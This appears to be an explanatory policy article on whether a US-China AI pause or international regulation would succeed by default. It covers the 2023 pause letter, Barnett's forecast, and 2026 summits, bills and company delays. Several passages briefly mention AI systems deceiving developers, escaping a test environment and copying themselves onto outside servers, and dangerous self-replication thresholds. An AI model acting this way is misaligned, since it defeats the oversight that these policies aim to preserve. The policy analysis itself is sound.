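# Would international AI regulation or a pause succeed or fail by default?

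## What it means to assume success or failure by default

International AI regulation means rules that governments agree on for building and using artificial intelligence. Proposals range from shared safety tests to a worldwide halt. Most concern frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. Many target training, in which a developer produces a model by running large amounts of data through specialised chips. Training uses compute, which is processing power measured in operations or chips. Lawmakers can use a limit on compute to define which models a rule covers. A pause is a temporary stop to training AI systems beyond a stated level, lasting until a set date or until a condition is met. A moratorium is a formal stop that a law or treaty imposes, with or without an end date. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it.

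Supporters of a pause want time to make advanced AI systems safe. Critics doubt that rival states would stop, or that stopping would help. Both often assume, without saying so, either that an agreement will work unless something goes wrong or that it will fail unless an unusual number of things go right.

Suppose the United States and China are considering a two-year pause in training frontier models while researchers work on technical alignment, which means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. In December 2026, a retired arms-control negotiator and a semiconductor analyst judge the idea from the same news. In September, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents, as ABC News reported in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety channel* (2026). In November, Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should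 always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent in The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). They left this agreement out of every written statement released after the talks, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). The same week, Washington tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips. Both governments have so far refused to slow AI through regulation, as Nautilus noted in *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse* (2026).

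A negotiator expects a pause between two governments to hold because both lose if an AI system escapes control, they are already talking, and leaders dislike breaking public promises. To change her mind, someone would have to identify what would make the pause fail, perhaps a hidden data centre. An analyst expects the pause to fail because it requires several things at once: the governments must agree on a limit, each must be able to check the other's data centres, no third country can take over the work, and both governments must resist companies that lose money every month. He would change his mind only if someone showed how each condition would be met.

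The negotiator holds a default-success assumption, which is that an effort will achieve its aim unless something specific goes wrong. The analyst holds a default-failure assumption, which is that an effort will miss its aim unless several demanding conditions are all met. Neither is making a factual error that the other could correct. No single person is known to have coined the two labels, but both attitudes are easy to find, sometimes in the same headline. The full title of the Atlantic Council's *Don't count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) continues, "Don't count them out either."

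### Three meanings of "default"

"Default" often means a forecast of what will happen if nobody makes an unusual effort, and that forecast depends on what counts as usual. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Dario Amodei, who heads Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, objected to picturing AI as a roll of dice with a fixed probability of disaster, because developers and governments can change the risk. Negotiators and governments can likewise change a treaty's chance of success. If a negotiator gives a pause a 60 percent chance of success and an analyst gives it 10 percent, they may be assuming different amounts of diplomacy.

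"Default" can also mean a rule about who bears the burden of proof. A criminal court presumes innocence without predicting an acquittal, and a person can likewise think that opponents of a pause must make the case against it, even if the pause will probably fail. Amodei and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, both worry about AI that humans cannot control. Amodei calls stopping or pausing development "both infeasible and undesirable" and would let it continue subject to risk assessments and outside tests, with the government able to block unsafe models. Casar responded with a bill for an outright ban, Common Dreams reported in *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026). They may well also disagree about a pause's chances, but much of their disagreement is over whether to start from a prohibition or from development that a failed test can stop.

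The third meaning is a claim about whether one failed part is enough to make the whole effort fail. Suppose a pause needs five things, each with an independent 80 percent chance. The chance of getting all five is 0.8^5, or about 33 percent. Now suppose there are five independent routes to a working pause, each with only a 20 percent chance, and any one of them is enough. The chance that at least one succeeds is about 67 percent, so someone can be pessimistic about each part and still think the whole will probably succeed. Real conditions are rarely independent. A frightening accident, for example, would make the US and Chinese governments more willing both to agree and to accept inspectors, which raises the 33 percent figure.

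Much of the dispute about pauses is over whether success or failure is the default. *Pause For Thought* (Alexander, 2023) describes a 2023 online debate in which David Manheim, who favours a moratorium, responded to the claim that one "isn't going to happen without a series of extremely improbable events happening simultaneously". He conceded that it would be harder than he had thought but rejected the claim, largely because he expected countries to want to preserve the status quo. His argument relies on a single broad motive to produce a moratorium, whereas his opponents think it would require many separate conditions.

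Drafters can also change an agreement's structure. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, proposes a pact with shared warning signs and enforceable brakes that does not require either side to trust the other. An analyst would then have to assess whether the brakes can be enforced instead of whether the two sides trust each other.

### What counts as success, and how an agreement can fail

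People who mean the same thing by "default" can still mean different things by "success". An agreement can meet four standards. Adoption means that the parties agree to it, compliance that they obey it, effect that it lowers the risk it was meant to lower, and exit that it ends or changes safely. For the two-year pause, adoption is a signature, compliance is two years without a forbidden training run, effect is a smaller chance of catastrophe than without the pause, and exit is getting through the first months of the third year safely.

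A law can be adopted with wide support and still fail to have its intended effect. In 1998 the US Congress passed the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, with strong support from both parties, to crack down on copyright violators. One provision made it illegal to bypass the digital locks on a work, even for someone who infringed no copyright. *My Thoughts on the Social Response to AI Risk* (Barnett, 2023) uses the case to show how legislators go wrong with a technology they don't fully understand. By some accounts, the rule discouraged cryptography research around the world and had only a minor impact on infringement. An AI law could likewise succeed on adoption, and even on compliance, but fail on effect. Congress might ban every training run above a fixed amount of compute, and every company might obey, but some years later better algorithms could make the same dangerous abilities possible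 under the limit.

The Shenzhen understanding is at the other end. The two leaders have adopted it, though only verbally. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) points out that neither side has explained how it will work in practice. Nobody outside the two governments can yet say what would count as a violation.

The standards also don't strictly build on one another, because states can occasionally break a treaty and still be safer for having it. In the same 2023 debate, Manheim argued that most treaties do some good even when they miss their stated aim, while his opponent thought that most treaties of this kind fail. Someone who counts only perfect compliance as success can disagree with someone who counts any reduction in risk about whether the same treaty succeeded.

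Failure can also take different forms. States may reach no agreement, they may reach one that does little, or the effort may backfire, meaning that an attempted or adopted agreement leaves the risk higher than no attempt would have. The blogger Scott Alexander, who summarized the debate in *Pause For Thought*, thinks that global treaties usually fail because states don't sign them or because they don't work, and calls it silly to worry that a pause would end in world dictatorship. Other participants worried mainly about backfire. Belrose (2023), in *AI Pause Will Likely Backfire*, expected a pause to push work towards less careful developers, and Barnett feared a pause that nobody could end.

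The kind of failure to expect matters as much as how likely failure is. A 10 percent chance of a working pause could be well worth pursuing if a failed attempt would use some diplomats' time but otherwise leave the world about where it was. It might not be worth pursuing if a failed attempt had a real chance of backfiring. So a person can firmly assume failure by default and still want governments to try.

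### The 2023 letter and the argument over what a pause is

The modern dispute goes back to March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released GPT-4. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit organisation that works on risks from powerful technologies, published an open letter, *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), whose page lists more than 31,000 signatures. The signatories asked all AI labs to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. They wanted the pause to be "public and verifiable" and to include all key actors, and they wanted governments to impose a moratorium if the labs could not arrange the pause quickly. Meanwhile, the labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, strict enough to make any system that followed them safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". This is a burden-of-proof default that puts the burden on developers.

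The Future of Life Institute's request for a pause was narrower than many people thought. The institute explained in *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023) that it did not want to halt all AI research or the use of systems already on the market.

No such pause followed. Six months later, the psychologist Gary Marcus, who had signed the letter, complained in the institute's *As Six-Month Pause Letter Expires, Experts Call for Regulation* (2023) that there had been much talk and many photo opportunities, but "no new laws have passed." If success means adoption, the letter failed outright. But not every signatory was aiming for adoption. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, wrote that he had supported the letter to make AI experts' fears known and to see how people responded, and he called the results "mindblowing". The institute could also point to hearings in Congress, emergency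 meetings at the White House and a stronger draft of the European Union's AI law.

In September 2023 the Effective Altruism Forum, a site for discussing how to do the most good with limited resources, held a debate on whether to pause AI. All the participants thought AI was dangerous, but they disagreed about what a pause was, whether it was possible, and whether it would help. The organisers could not find anyone to defend the letter's own proposal. According to Alexander, the letter was a compromise that people had signed to show support for one of the stronger positions behind it.

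He sorted those positions by what the pause was for. Some participants wanted a "surgical" pause, timed to begin just before dangerous AI arrives and to last a little less than the lead over the nearest rival. If China were two years behind, they thought the West should stop for just under two years. He admits that nobody may know when that moment has come or how long the lead is. Others, including Manheim, wanted to stop only until governments had set up a regulator. Still others wanted a total stop, and some wanted no pause at all.

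Manheim was surprised by how misleading the terms had been, and thought that many opponents were against something that supporters had not proposed. In the comments under Belrose's post, one reader accused her of attacking a straw man, saying she had written about a temporary measure by some countries when the proposal was a stopgap on the way to international regulation. The reply was that the two "really seem like the same thing". The difference matters for a forecast, because a stopgap can succeed by lasting until something better replaces it, while a measure by some countries has to work despite all the others for as long as it runs.

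Most proposals differ in who stops, what triggers the stop, and what ends it. A unilateral pause binds one company or country, while a global pause binds every state that could train a frontier model. The US-China pause in the opening example falls between the two, and whether it would be enough depends on how many other countries could take up the work. The table lists some actual proposals alongside the conditional pause that one participant defended in 2023.

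| Proposal | Who stops | What starts it | What ends it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All AI labs | The request itself, or a government moratorium | A period of at least six months |
| Conditional pause, as argued in September 2023 | Any developer whose model crosses a danger threshold | A test result | Evidence from the developer that the harm will not occur |
| Statement on Superintelligence, September 2025 | Everyone | A prohibition | Scientific consensus on safety and strong public support |
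| Sanders-Casar bill, September 2026 | Developers in the United States | An act of Congress | Nothing; the ban is permanent |
| Inference-only chips, October 2026 | Frontier developers | An end to making chips that can train new models | A period of perhaps ten years |
| Anthropic's delay, November 2026 | One company | The company's own decision | At least six weeks, longer if safety work falls short |

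*'Beyond our control'* (The Business Times, 2026) reported the Anthropic delay, which applies to the first large stage of training for the company's next model. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. The delay is the only entry in the table that anyone has carried out, and it needed the fewest people to agree.

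The bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Casar would also create a Cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence, according to *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'* (Barrett, 2026). The bill uses "superintelligence" to mean AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all mental work, which its sponsors hope nobody will build. US officials now use "super intelligence", or SI, for AI in general, so Bessent's remarks about SI after Shenzhen concerned ordinary military software as well.

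Conditional and unconditional pauses fail in different ways. An unconditional pause starts at once and covers every model above a fixed limit, such as the amount of compute used to train GPT-4. A conditional pause starts only when a test shows that a model has a dangerous ability. For example, a model might trigger the pause if it can complete, with 80 percent reliability, 80 percent of the steps needed to copy itself to new computers and keep running there without help. Work resumes only when the developer can show that the ability will not lead to harm.

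The case for a conditional pause is partly political. Nobody has to give up anything they are doing today, and most people can accept that a company shouldn't build a very dangerous system. If a model later fails a test, that evidence might also persuade a sceptical legislator. The case is also partly scientific, since a later pause gives safety researchers more capable models to study.

Critics in the 2023 debate replied that the plan required too many steps. The tests have to detect the danger, people have to care about the result, and thousands of employees at several companies then have to stop at short notice, just when the models have become most valuable. One critic argued that stopping is a social process that may take years, so the last possible moment is the worst time to begin. A conditional pause needs less from politicians now but relies more on measurement later. Whether someone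 sees it as a default success or as one more condition to meet depends on whether they trust the tests.

### Barnett's forecast of a strong social response

In late 2023 Matthew Barnett, then a researcher at Epoch AI, an institute that studies AI trends, argued that people worried about AI started from the wrong default assumption about how society would respond. In their stories of catastrophe, he wrote, they took for granted an "inattentive humanity" that would ignore the danger until it was too late. As evidence against this, he cited President Biden's executive order on AI safety, the British government's AI safety summit, hearings in Congress, a statement by leading scientists about the risk of extinction, and the pause letter. All of this had happened while AI still had a tiny effect on the economy.

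He expected the rules to grow stricter as the systems grew more powerful. He argued that people think ahead and often listen to experts, and that they would naturally care about preventing AI from killing everyone. He also expected AI's abilities to improve visibly over years, which would leave time to study failures. He therefore thought substantial regulation would come by default, and that advocates would do better to make it well targeted than to campaign for it to exist.

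Barnett gave a 60 to 90 percent probability that the United States would adopt, before 2035, safety rules with sensible requirements for uncovering deception in the most powerful models. Such rules might require developers to test a model in a simulated world or have a second model check its answers for lies. Assuming that AI powerful enough to transform society arrived before 2035, he put the probability at 75 to 94 percent.

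Barnett's forecast is about adoption. The word "sensible" also requires the text to be of some quality, but he did not claim that the tests would catch every deception. He allowed that the world might act aggressively and still barely change the probability of extinction because the policies were badly designed. One critic agreed with him about adoption but disagreed about effect. This critic bet "yes" in a prediction market that Barnett had set up on the question, but still thought the problem of deceptive AI would likely remain mostly unsolved in 2035.

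Barnett was optimistic about one country's domestic rules, not about a treaty or a pause, and he opposed most forms of pause. Citing him for the view that a global moratorium would succeed by default applies his optimism to something he argued against.

The replies also showed that "default" is ambiguous. The same critic objected that the market was about what would happen in the world, while the argument was about what would happen without the efforts of people worried about AI. Those people had done a lot to bring about the events Barnett cited. Barnett answered that a forecast that left out their efforts had little value, because they would almost certainly make them. That is a reasonable view of prediction, but his advice to campaigners depended on what would happen without them. It makes sense for them to leave a task alone only if it would get done anyway, and no market can settle whether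 it would.

Events since then have given Barnett's prediction mixed support. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, wrote that AI legislation in the United States had "largely stalled" by the end of November 2026. Barnett explicitly predicted a trajectory, with policy tightening as AI became a larger part of life, and so far federal law has developed much more slowly than the technology. His deadline is still eight years off. Democrats take control of both chambers of Congress in January 2027, and their leaders have joined the calls for a bill, though they may have to get it past a president who has dismissed the case for one.

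## What governments and AI companies have agreed so far

Between November 2023 and early December 2026, governments signed several declarations on AI and set up two United Nations bodies, the United States and China opened talks, and the European Union passed a binding law. No state has agreed to limit how capable a model its companies may train.

### Summits, the United Nations and European law

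The British government held the first global summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, joined the European Union in a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. They promised to study the risks together and to keep meeting. They have kept that promise, but it is hard to break, so this is weak evidence that they would obey a stricter one. As a practical result of the summit, Britain launched an institute that tests frontier models with the developers' cooperation.

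At the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies went further than any government had. Each promised to publish the level of risk it would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below that level. As written, this is a conditional pause, but each company chose its own threshold and would decide whether its models had crossed it, and nobody could penalise a company that changed its mind.

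In Paris in February 2025, about sixty countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain declined, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech there. A year later, in Delhi, the United States and China both endorsed the closing declaration, which relied on voluntary measures. The United States therefore did not abandon the summits after Paris, but governments have never been asked to give anything up at them.

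The UN General Assembly created its two AI bodies in August 2025. One is a scientific panel of forty experts who summarise research for governments but do not prescribe policy or cover military uses. The other is a yearly dialogue among governments. The United States voted against the panel's list of members in February 2026. China's foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, called for giving the UN a central role in governing AI, according to Yeni Safak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*.

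Governments have also signed a treaty on AI, which the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with members well beyond the EU, opened for signature in September 2024. The United States, under President Biden, was among the first to sign. States that ratify it must protect human rights, democracy and the rule of law when they use AI, but the treaty does not limit the training of AI systems.

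Of the measures agreed so far, the EU's AI Act has the strongest enforcement. It applies to any company that offers a general-purpose model in Europe, wherever the company is based, so American and Chinese developers must follow it or give up a large market. The law presumes that a model carries "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 operations. The developer must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents. The European Commission can fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and can order it to restrict or withdraw a model.

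The Act imposes duties on companies whose models cross the 10^25 threshold, but companies that fulfill them may train models as large as they like. A developer could also keep its most capable model off the European market and keep improving it elsewhere. Systems built only for military or national security use are exempt. The Act is therefore good evidence that a large group of democracies can bind foreign AI companies, but weaker evidence about a pause, because European lawmakers never had to order a company to stop.

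### The September agreement in two versions

President Trump and President Xi met three times between May and November 2026, in Beijing, Washington and Shenzhen (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Their agreement on AI came out of the Washington visit in late September. Just before the talks, Trump wrote on social media that he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China wanted the same (The Korea Times, 2026, *Trump hails 'truly great friendship' with Xi*). Xi said the two countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control.

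Each government then published its own account of the agreement, and *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the key sentences from both, which nearly match. The two countries set up a dialogue "to exchange views on risks and benefits", scheduled the next exchange for November, and agreed to establish a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Neither account commits a government to limit training, admit inspectors or tell the other what its companies are building.

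The main difference is in the name. The White House called the new forum the U.S.-China Super Intelligence Dialogue. Its fact sheet, reprinted in Tulsa Today's *Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), lists an agreement between the leaders to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". The Chinese government called the forum the China-U.S. AI Dialogue and has kept the older term in its own announcements, including the one in Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026). Asked about the wording, China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", according to Mint's *US-China AI hotline*.

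US officials use "superintelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American name for the talks can wrongly suggest that they are about whether to build machines that outthink humanity. Senator Sanders proposes to ban superintelligence and Trump says he will not let anyone stifle it, but they mean different things by the word.

Accounts also differ on whether the dialogue has begun. Yeni Safak called the November session the first. China's commerce ministry said the two sides had held the first session in September, during trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US agree to convene the next AI dialogue*. The American phrase "next exchange" fits the Chinese account better.

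According to the same ministry statement, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng lead the dialogue under the mechanism for economic and trade talks. Both are senior enough to get a president's attention. But the arrangement also ties AI to trade, so a dispute over tariffs could end the AI talks too. The current trade truce runs only until 10 January 2027.

Bessent has been more specific about the agenda than either official text. He said the talks could cover responses to AI agents that nobody can control, and to the spread of cyber and biological weapons to groups outside any government. In a speech on 10 November, he said he also expected the two sides to share methods for testing advanced models before release, as The Straits Times reported in *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). A future pause would need to address these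 topics. Shared tests, for instance, could help both governments agree on when a model is dangerous enough to stop. But Bessent was describing what he hoped to discuss, and he warned in the same speech that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

*President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, reports Xi's side of the September conversation. He wanted the two countries to continue their dialogue, prevent the misuse of AI together and "draw on each other's strengths, not guard against each other". China was also asking the United States to loosen its restrictions on advanced chips. In October Foreign Minister Wang Yi called for the two countries to discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance*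 (2026).

China officially favours global rules and the United States officially opposes them. But the kind of rules China has described could be adopted worldwide without delaying any training runs, so the United States has not refused a Chinese offer to slow down. Xi's proposals have mostly been about spreading the technology. The Daily Jagran (2026) reported that in July he urged countries to take advantage of open-source AI, which anyone can download and modify, and offered to help developing nations build their own abilities. He later proposed an open-source AI community for the BRICS group of emerging economies.

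The incident channel is the most concrete result of the Washington visit. Commentators have compared it to the Cold War "red telephone" between Washington and Moscow, but Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to justify using it, or what each side would tell the other. If an AI agent escaped from a Chinese company's test environment and started copying itself onto American servers, a call from Beijing within the hour might prevent Washington from treating the incident as an attack, but the published text doesn't oblige Beijing to call.

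CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, though analysts thought the new working groups could help keep disputes from escalating. The channel could similarly lower the risk of a misunderstood AI incident starting a war, but it would do much less about an AI system that neither government can control.

### What Trump and Xi said in Shenzhen

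The Shenzhen understanding of 19 November, that humans should take part in military decisions, is even harder to assess. It came from a meeting of about an hour on the sidelines of a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders, and the public knows of it mainly through a television interview that Bessent gave the next day.

In that interview Bessent described it in more than one way. He said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, but also that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions" and that no major operation should begin without a human involved. An automatic system that shoots down small drones over a base would break a rule about any military decision, but probably not one about major actions. Both armies would find the weaker rule much easier to accept, since it would not restrict most of their automated equipment.

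The Chinese account is broader and does not mention the armed forces. According to Xinhua, as quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and ensure that it "remains under human control". The two accounts are compatible, but the specifically military commitment depends on Bessent's account.

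Presidents Biden and Xi had already affirmed in November 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. The Shenzhen understanding covers much more, if Bessent's account is right. But the 2024 statement was narrow enough for each side to say what would violate it, and the White House put it in writing.

Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a Washington research institute, told VOA that governments need to define which decisions must stay in human hands. Otherwise, he said, commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. A person who approves every recommendation within seconds has very little control over the decisions, despite being involved in each one. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to preserve human judgment in the US military's use of AI, but Congress has passed neither, as Frudd (2026) noted in *Bessent*,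 an Epoch Times article. In September the Pentagon announced a new command for autonomous warfare.

In Shenzhen that week, Trump told the assembled leaders, "We oppose any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle SI". Back at the White House, however, he announced that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails". He also told a reporter that both leaders wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", but not if the rules would destroy trillions of dollars of value. The White House did not answer The Epoch Times' request for more detail about the agreement.

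These statements are more consistent than they look. Trump objects to rules that come from a global body or slow the industry down, but he is open to modest ones that he negotiates with Xi himself. An agreement to share warnings would meet those conditions. A two-year pause in frontier training almost certainly wouldn't, because it is meant to slow the industry and would cost investors an enormous amount.

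On 16 November the US Commerce Department took the most forceful measure of the week, which restricted only China. It tightened its limits on China's access to advanced chips and extended them to chips in overseas data centres where Chinese companies can rent computing power. Bessent told the same interviewer that Nvidia's second-tier H200 remains the best chip China can buy with a licence, and that few Chinese orders have come in, according to The Straits Times. Export controls come closest in the record to a binding limit on AI development, but one government imposes them on its rival and justifies them as a way to stay ahead. They show that officials are willing to control compute, but not that any government would accept such a limit on itself.

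### Slowing down without a treaty

On 28 July 2026, 1,134 employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, published a letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Stan (2026) reported in *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* that the signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Anthropic and OpenAI endorsed the letter as companies.

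The 2026 signatories asked governments to make sure that AI development could be slowed later, if its developers could no longer keep up with it. Unlike the 2023 pause letter, they did not ask anyone to stop or slow down yet. Their request is smaller, but it comes from people who would have to slow down themselves. It also addresses a weakness of the conditional pause, which is that the means of stopping may not exist when a test shows that a company should stop.

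The letter is not binding, and the accord that technology executives signed with Trump in September is voluntary, so an executive who breaks it faces embarrassment at most. The signatories were Sam Altman of OpenAI, Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang, then head of Nvidia. They agreed to measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety, according to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). The accord leaves room for later regulation, but Trump has encouraged what he calls "self-policing".

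Even so, if outside auditors see the same evidence at every leading company, governments will learn how safety tests work in practice, and a later law could make the audits compulsory. The companies could also choose friendly auditors and use their reports to argue that no law is necessary. The accord is too recent for anyone to know which will happen.

Amodei has proposed the most detailed rules of any of the signatories. He argued in an essay in September that AI progress should slow enough for safety work to keep up. In a second essay, on 30 November, he outlined a law to bring that about. Common Dreams summarised its main provisions:

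- Companies would have to assess the risks before training an advanced model or using it internally.
- Independent testers would examine models, and the government could block an unsafe one.
- Outside evaluators would work inside the companies with the access that an employee has.
- A company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a powerful new model to develop its successor.
- Companies would have to meet set safety thresholds before advancing their models further.

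The waiting period limits the speed of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. If each model could produce its successor in 30 days, a company could build about twelve generations in a year. If it had to wait 90 days before using each new model, each generation would take 120 days, and the company could build only three. If a generation took 180 days to build, the same wait would reduce the pace much less, from two generations a year to about 1.3. The rule therefore slows a company most when self-improvement is fastest. But it does not limit how much better each generation can be, and a single large jump might be enough to cause a disaster.

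Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety non-profit, thinks the proposed waiting periods are too short. He said that nothing in the plan would stop AI progress from "dramatically accelerating". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, a research group, object to judging models case by case because neither scientists nor regulators know how to reliably predict what a model may become able to do. They fear that companies would continue dangerous work with official approval. This is a serious objection to any plan that relies on tests, including a treaty that begins with a conditional pause.

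The proposal would still be a large change. The US government cannot now require such an assessment before a company trains a model, and Amodei would give it the power to say no. His proposal falls between the voluntary accord and a pause.

Anthropic has already put part of its chief executive's thinking into practice by delaying for at least six weeks to improve the next model's security and alignment. It did so voluntarily and despite strong competitors, which is some evidence against the view that no leading company will slow down unless all the others do. The delay is not much evidence about a two-year pause, which would last about seventeen times as long as six weeks and which Anthropic could not end when it liked.

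Charlie Bullock, senior policy director at LawAI, a group that studies AI regulation, thinks people should judge Anthropic by its lobbying. He said the only federal bill it has supported was an industry draft in October that would have overridden certain state AI laws. The draft would also have let the government block a dangerous model only if it posed an imminent catastrophic harm. Amodei now promises to make a stronger law one of his top priorities. Bullock predicts that Anthropic will keep opposing strong legislation. He suggests testing this by writing the bill that Amodei's essay describes and seeing whether the company supports it.

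### The bills before Congress

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, would go furthest. It would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal regulations are in place. Some participants in the 2023 debate had wanted a stopgap like this pause. Its length would depend on how fast the federal government can write rules, and Congress has so far failed to agree on any. A pause meant to be short could last for years, or lawmakers could end it early by passing weak rules that they call comprehensive.

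The bill has not passed, so it binds nobody. If it did pass, it would bind only developers under American law, and China would decide separately whether to follow. It might still make a treaty easier to reach, because American negotiators could offer a limit that their own country had already accepted. Critics of unilateral pauses would answer that if the United States had already stopped on its own, China would have less reason to make concessions to get the same result.

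Other proposals in Congress would require less. Some lawmakers want federal safety standards, continuous independent evaluation of frontier models or mandatory incident reporting. Some want companies to keep a "kill switch" to shut down their systems after a breach. Members of both parties have sponsored bills, but they disagree about whether a federal law should override the growing number of state laws. In March the White House sent Congress its own framework, which focused on child protection, electricity prices, intellectual property, censorship and worker training, but did not make loss of control over AI a priority.

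Outside Congress, a new group called Irreplaceable has started a campaign to halt all frontier AI development, modelled on the nuclear freeze movement of the 1980s. Its executive director, Phil Aroneanu, argues that a pause would give a slow legislature time to write a good law. Nat Purser, who works for an institute that supports compulsory audits, told AP that she is more optimistic about federal regulation than she was a year ago because of growing public interest and pressure from state laws. Her optimism is about audits and standards, so it doesn't support the case for expecting a halt.

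### How the record looks from each side

The table scores the main steps on the four standards of adoption, compliance, effect and exit. "Effect" here means a change in the risk of losing control of AI or of a catastrophe involving AI.

| Step | Adoption | Compliance | Effect | Exit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summit declarations, 2023–2026 | Many states; the US and Britain refused in Paris | Very little to obey | Indirect, through testing institutes | Nothing to end |
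| UN panel and dialogue | Yes, despite US opposition to the panel's members | States attend or stay away | Advice only | Nothing to end |
| EU AI Act | Binding law | Fines and market bans are possible | Safety duties, with no cap on training | EU lawmakers can amend it |
| US-China dialogue and channel | Agreed by both governments | No published definition of an incident | Depends on whether they use the channel | Either side can stop taking part |
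| Shenzhen understanding | Verbal | Nobody can yet identify a violation | Unknown | Either side can drop it |
| White House accord | Six executives | Voluntary | Depends on the auditors | Any company can stop |
| Anthropic's delay | One company | The company reports on itself | More time for safety work on one model | The company decides |
| Sanders-Casar bill | Not passed | None yet | None yet | The pause would end with new federal rules; the ban would stay |

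People who expect international regulation or a pause to fail by default can point to the agreements made so far. States and companies have readily signed texts that were easy to comply with because they demanded little. The one strong law comes from the EU, where none of the leading American or Chinese developers is based. Three years after the Bletchley summit, the United States and China, the two governments that matter most for a pause, have agreed to talk, to warn each other about incidents they have not publicly defined, and to keep humans involved in decisions they have not listed. Over the same period, the United States has tightened its chip controls to stay ahead of China.

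Someone who expects success by default can point to the recent trend. In February 2025 the US government declined to sign a general statement about inclusive AI. By the end of 2026 its treasury secretary was in charge of AI talks with China and hoped to exchange methods for testing models before release. Separately, the head of a leading AI company was asking for a law that could block his own company's products.

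The two governments can also act fairly quickly on a summit promise when they want to. They chartered a Board of Trade in May and held its first meeting, by video, on 13 November. George Chen of The Asia Group, a consultancy, told Ng that the two sides may prefer to begin with easy subjects such as farm trade, to show results and build trust. On this view, a serious effort would start with vague AI agreements.

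The agreements so far could be the start of a serious effort or part of one that never becomes serious. The United States and China had already held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, but those did not become a regular series. Talks between rivals can lead to limits, or they can go on for years as a substitute for them. As of December 2026, it is too early to tell which will happen, because the new dialogue is less than three months old.

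The record does support the analyst on one point. If "by default" means that governments keep making about the same effort as now, the likely result over the next year or two is more dialogue, more audits and perhaps a modest American law. A US-China pause would require both presidents to accept something that neither has proposed and that one has repeatedly spoken against. The record offers much less evidence on the negotiator's claim that a pause would hold once the two governments had agreed to it, because no government has adopted one.

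The next test is the summit of the G20, a group of large economies, whose leaders are due to meet at Trump's resort in Doral, near Miami, on 14 and 15 December, according to WLRN's *The G20 summit is coming to Miami* (2026). Trump and Xi are expected to hold their fourth meeting of the year there. NDTV Profit's *Navigating A Narrowed Agenda* reports that the United States has cut the group's sixteen working groups to four tracks and put deregulation and innovation at the centre. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything* (Stan, 2026) reports that, according to a White House official, Washington would press the other members not to establish new bodies to oversee AI. The summit is therefore very unlikely to create a new global regulator. The two presidents could still give outsiders a commitment specific enough to check by publishing a written version of the Shenzhen understanding or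 a list of the incidents that each must report to the other.

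## What earlier treaties and moratoriums suggest

No government has adopted a pause on AI, so any estimate of how one would go has to start from other kinds of agreements. Forecasters often begin with a base rate, the share of comparable past efforts that succeeded, and then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the new case. Deciding which efforts are comparable is the hard part. A two-year pause between the United States and China would be a treaty, an arms-control agreement, a halt to research and a limit on a valuable product. Each of those categories has a different record, so the choice of category determines much of the estimate.

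### How well treaties work on average

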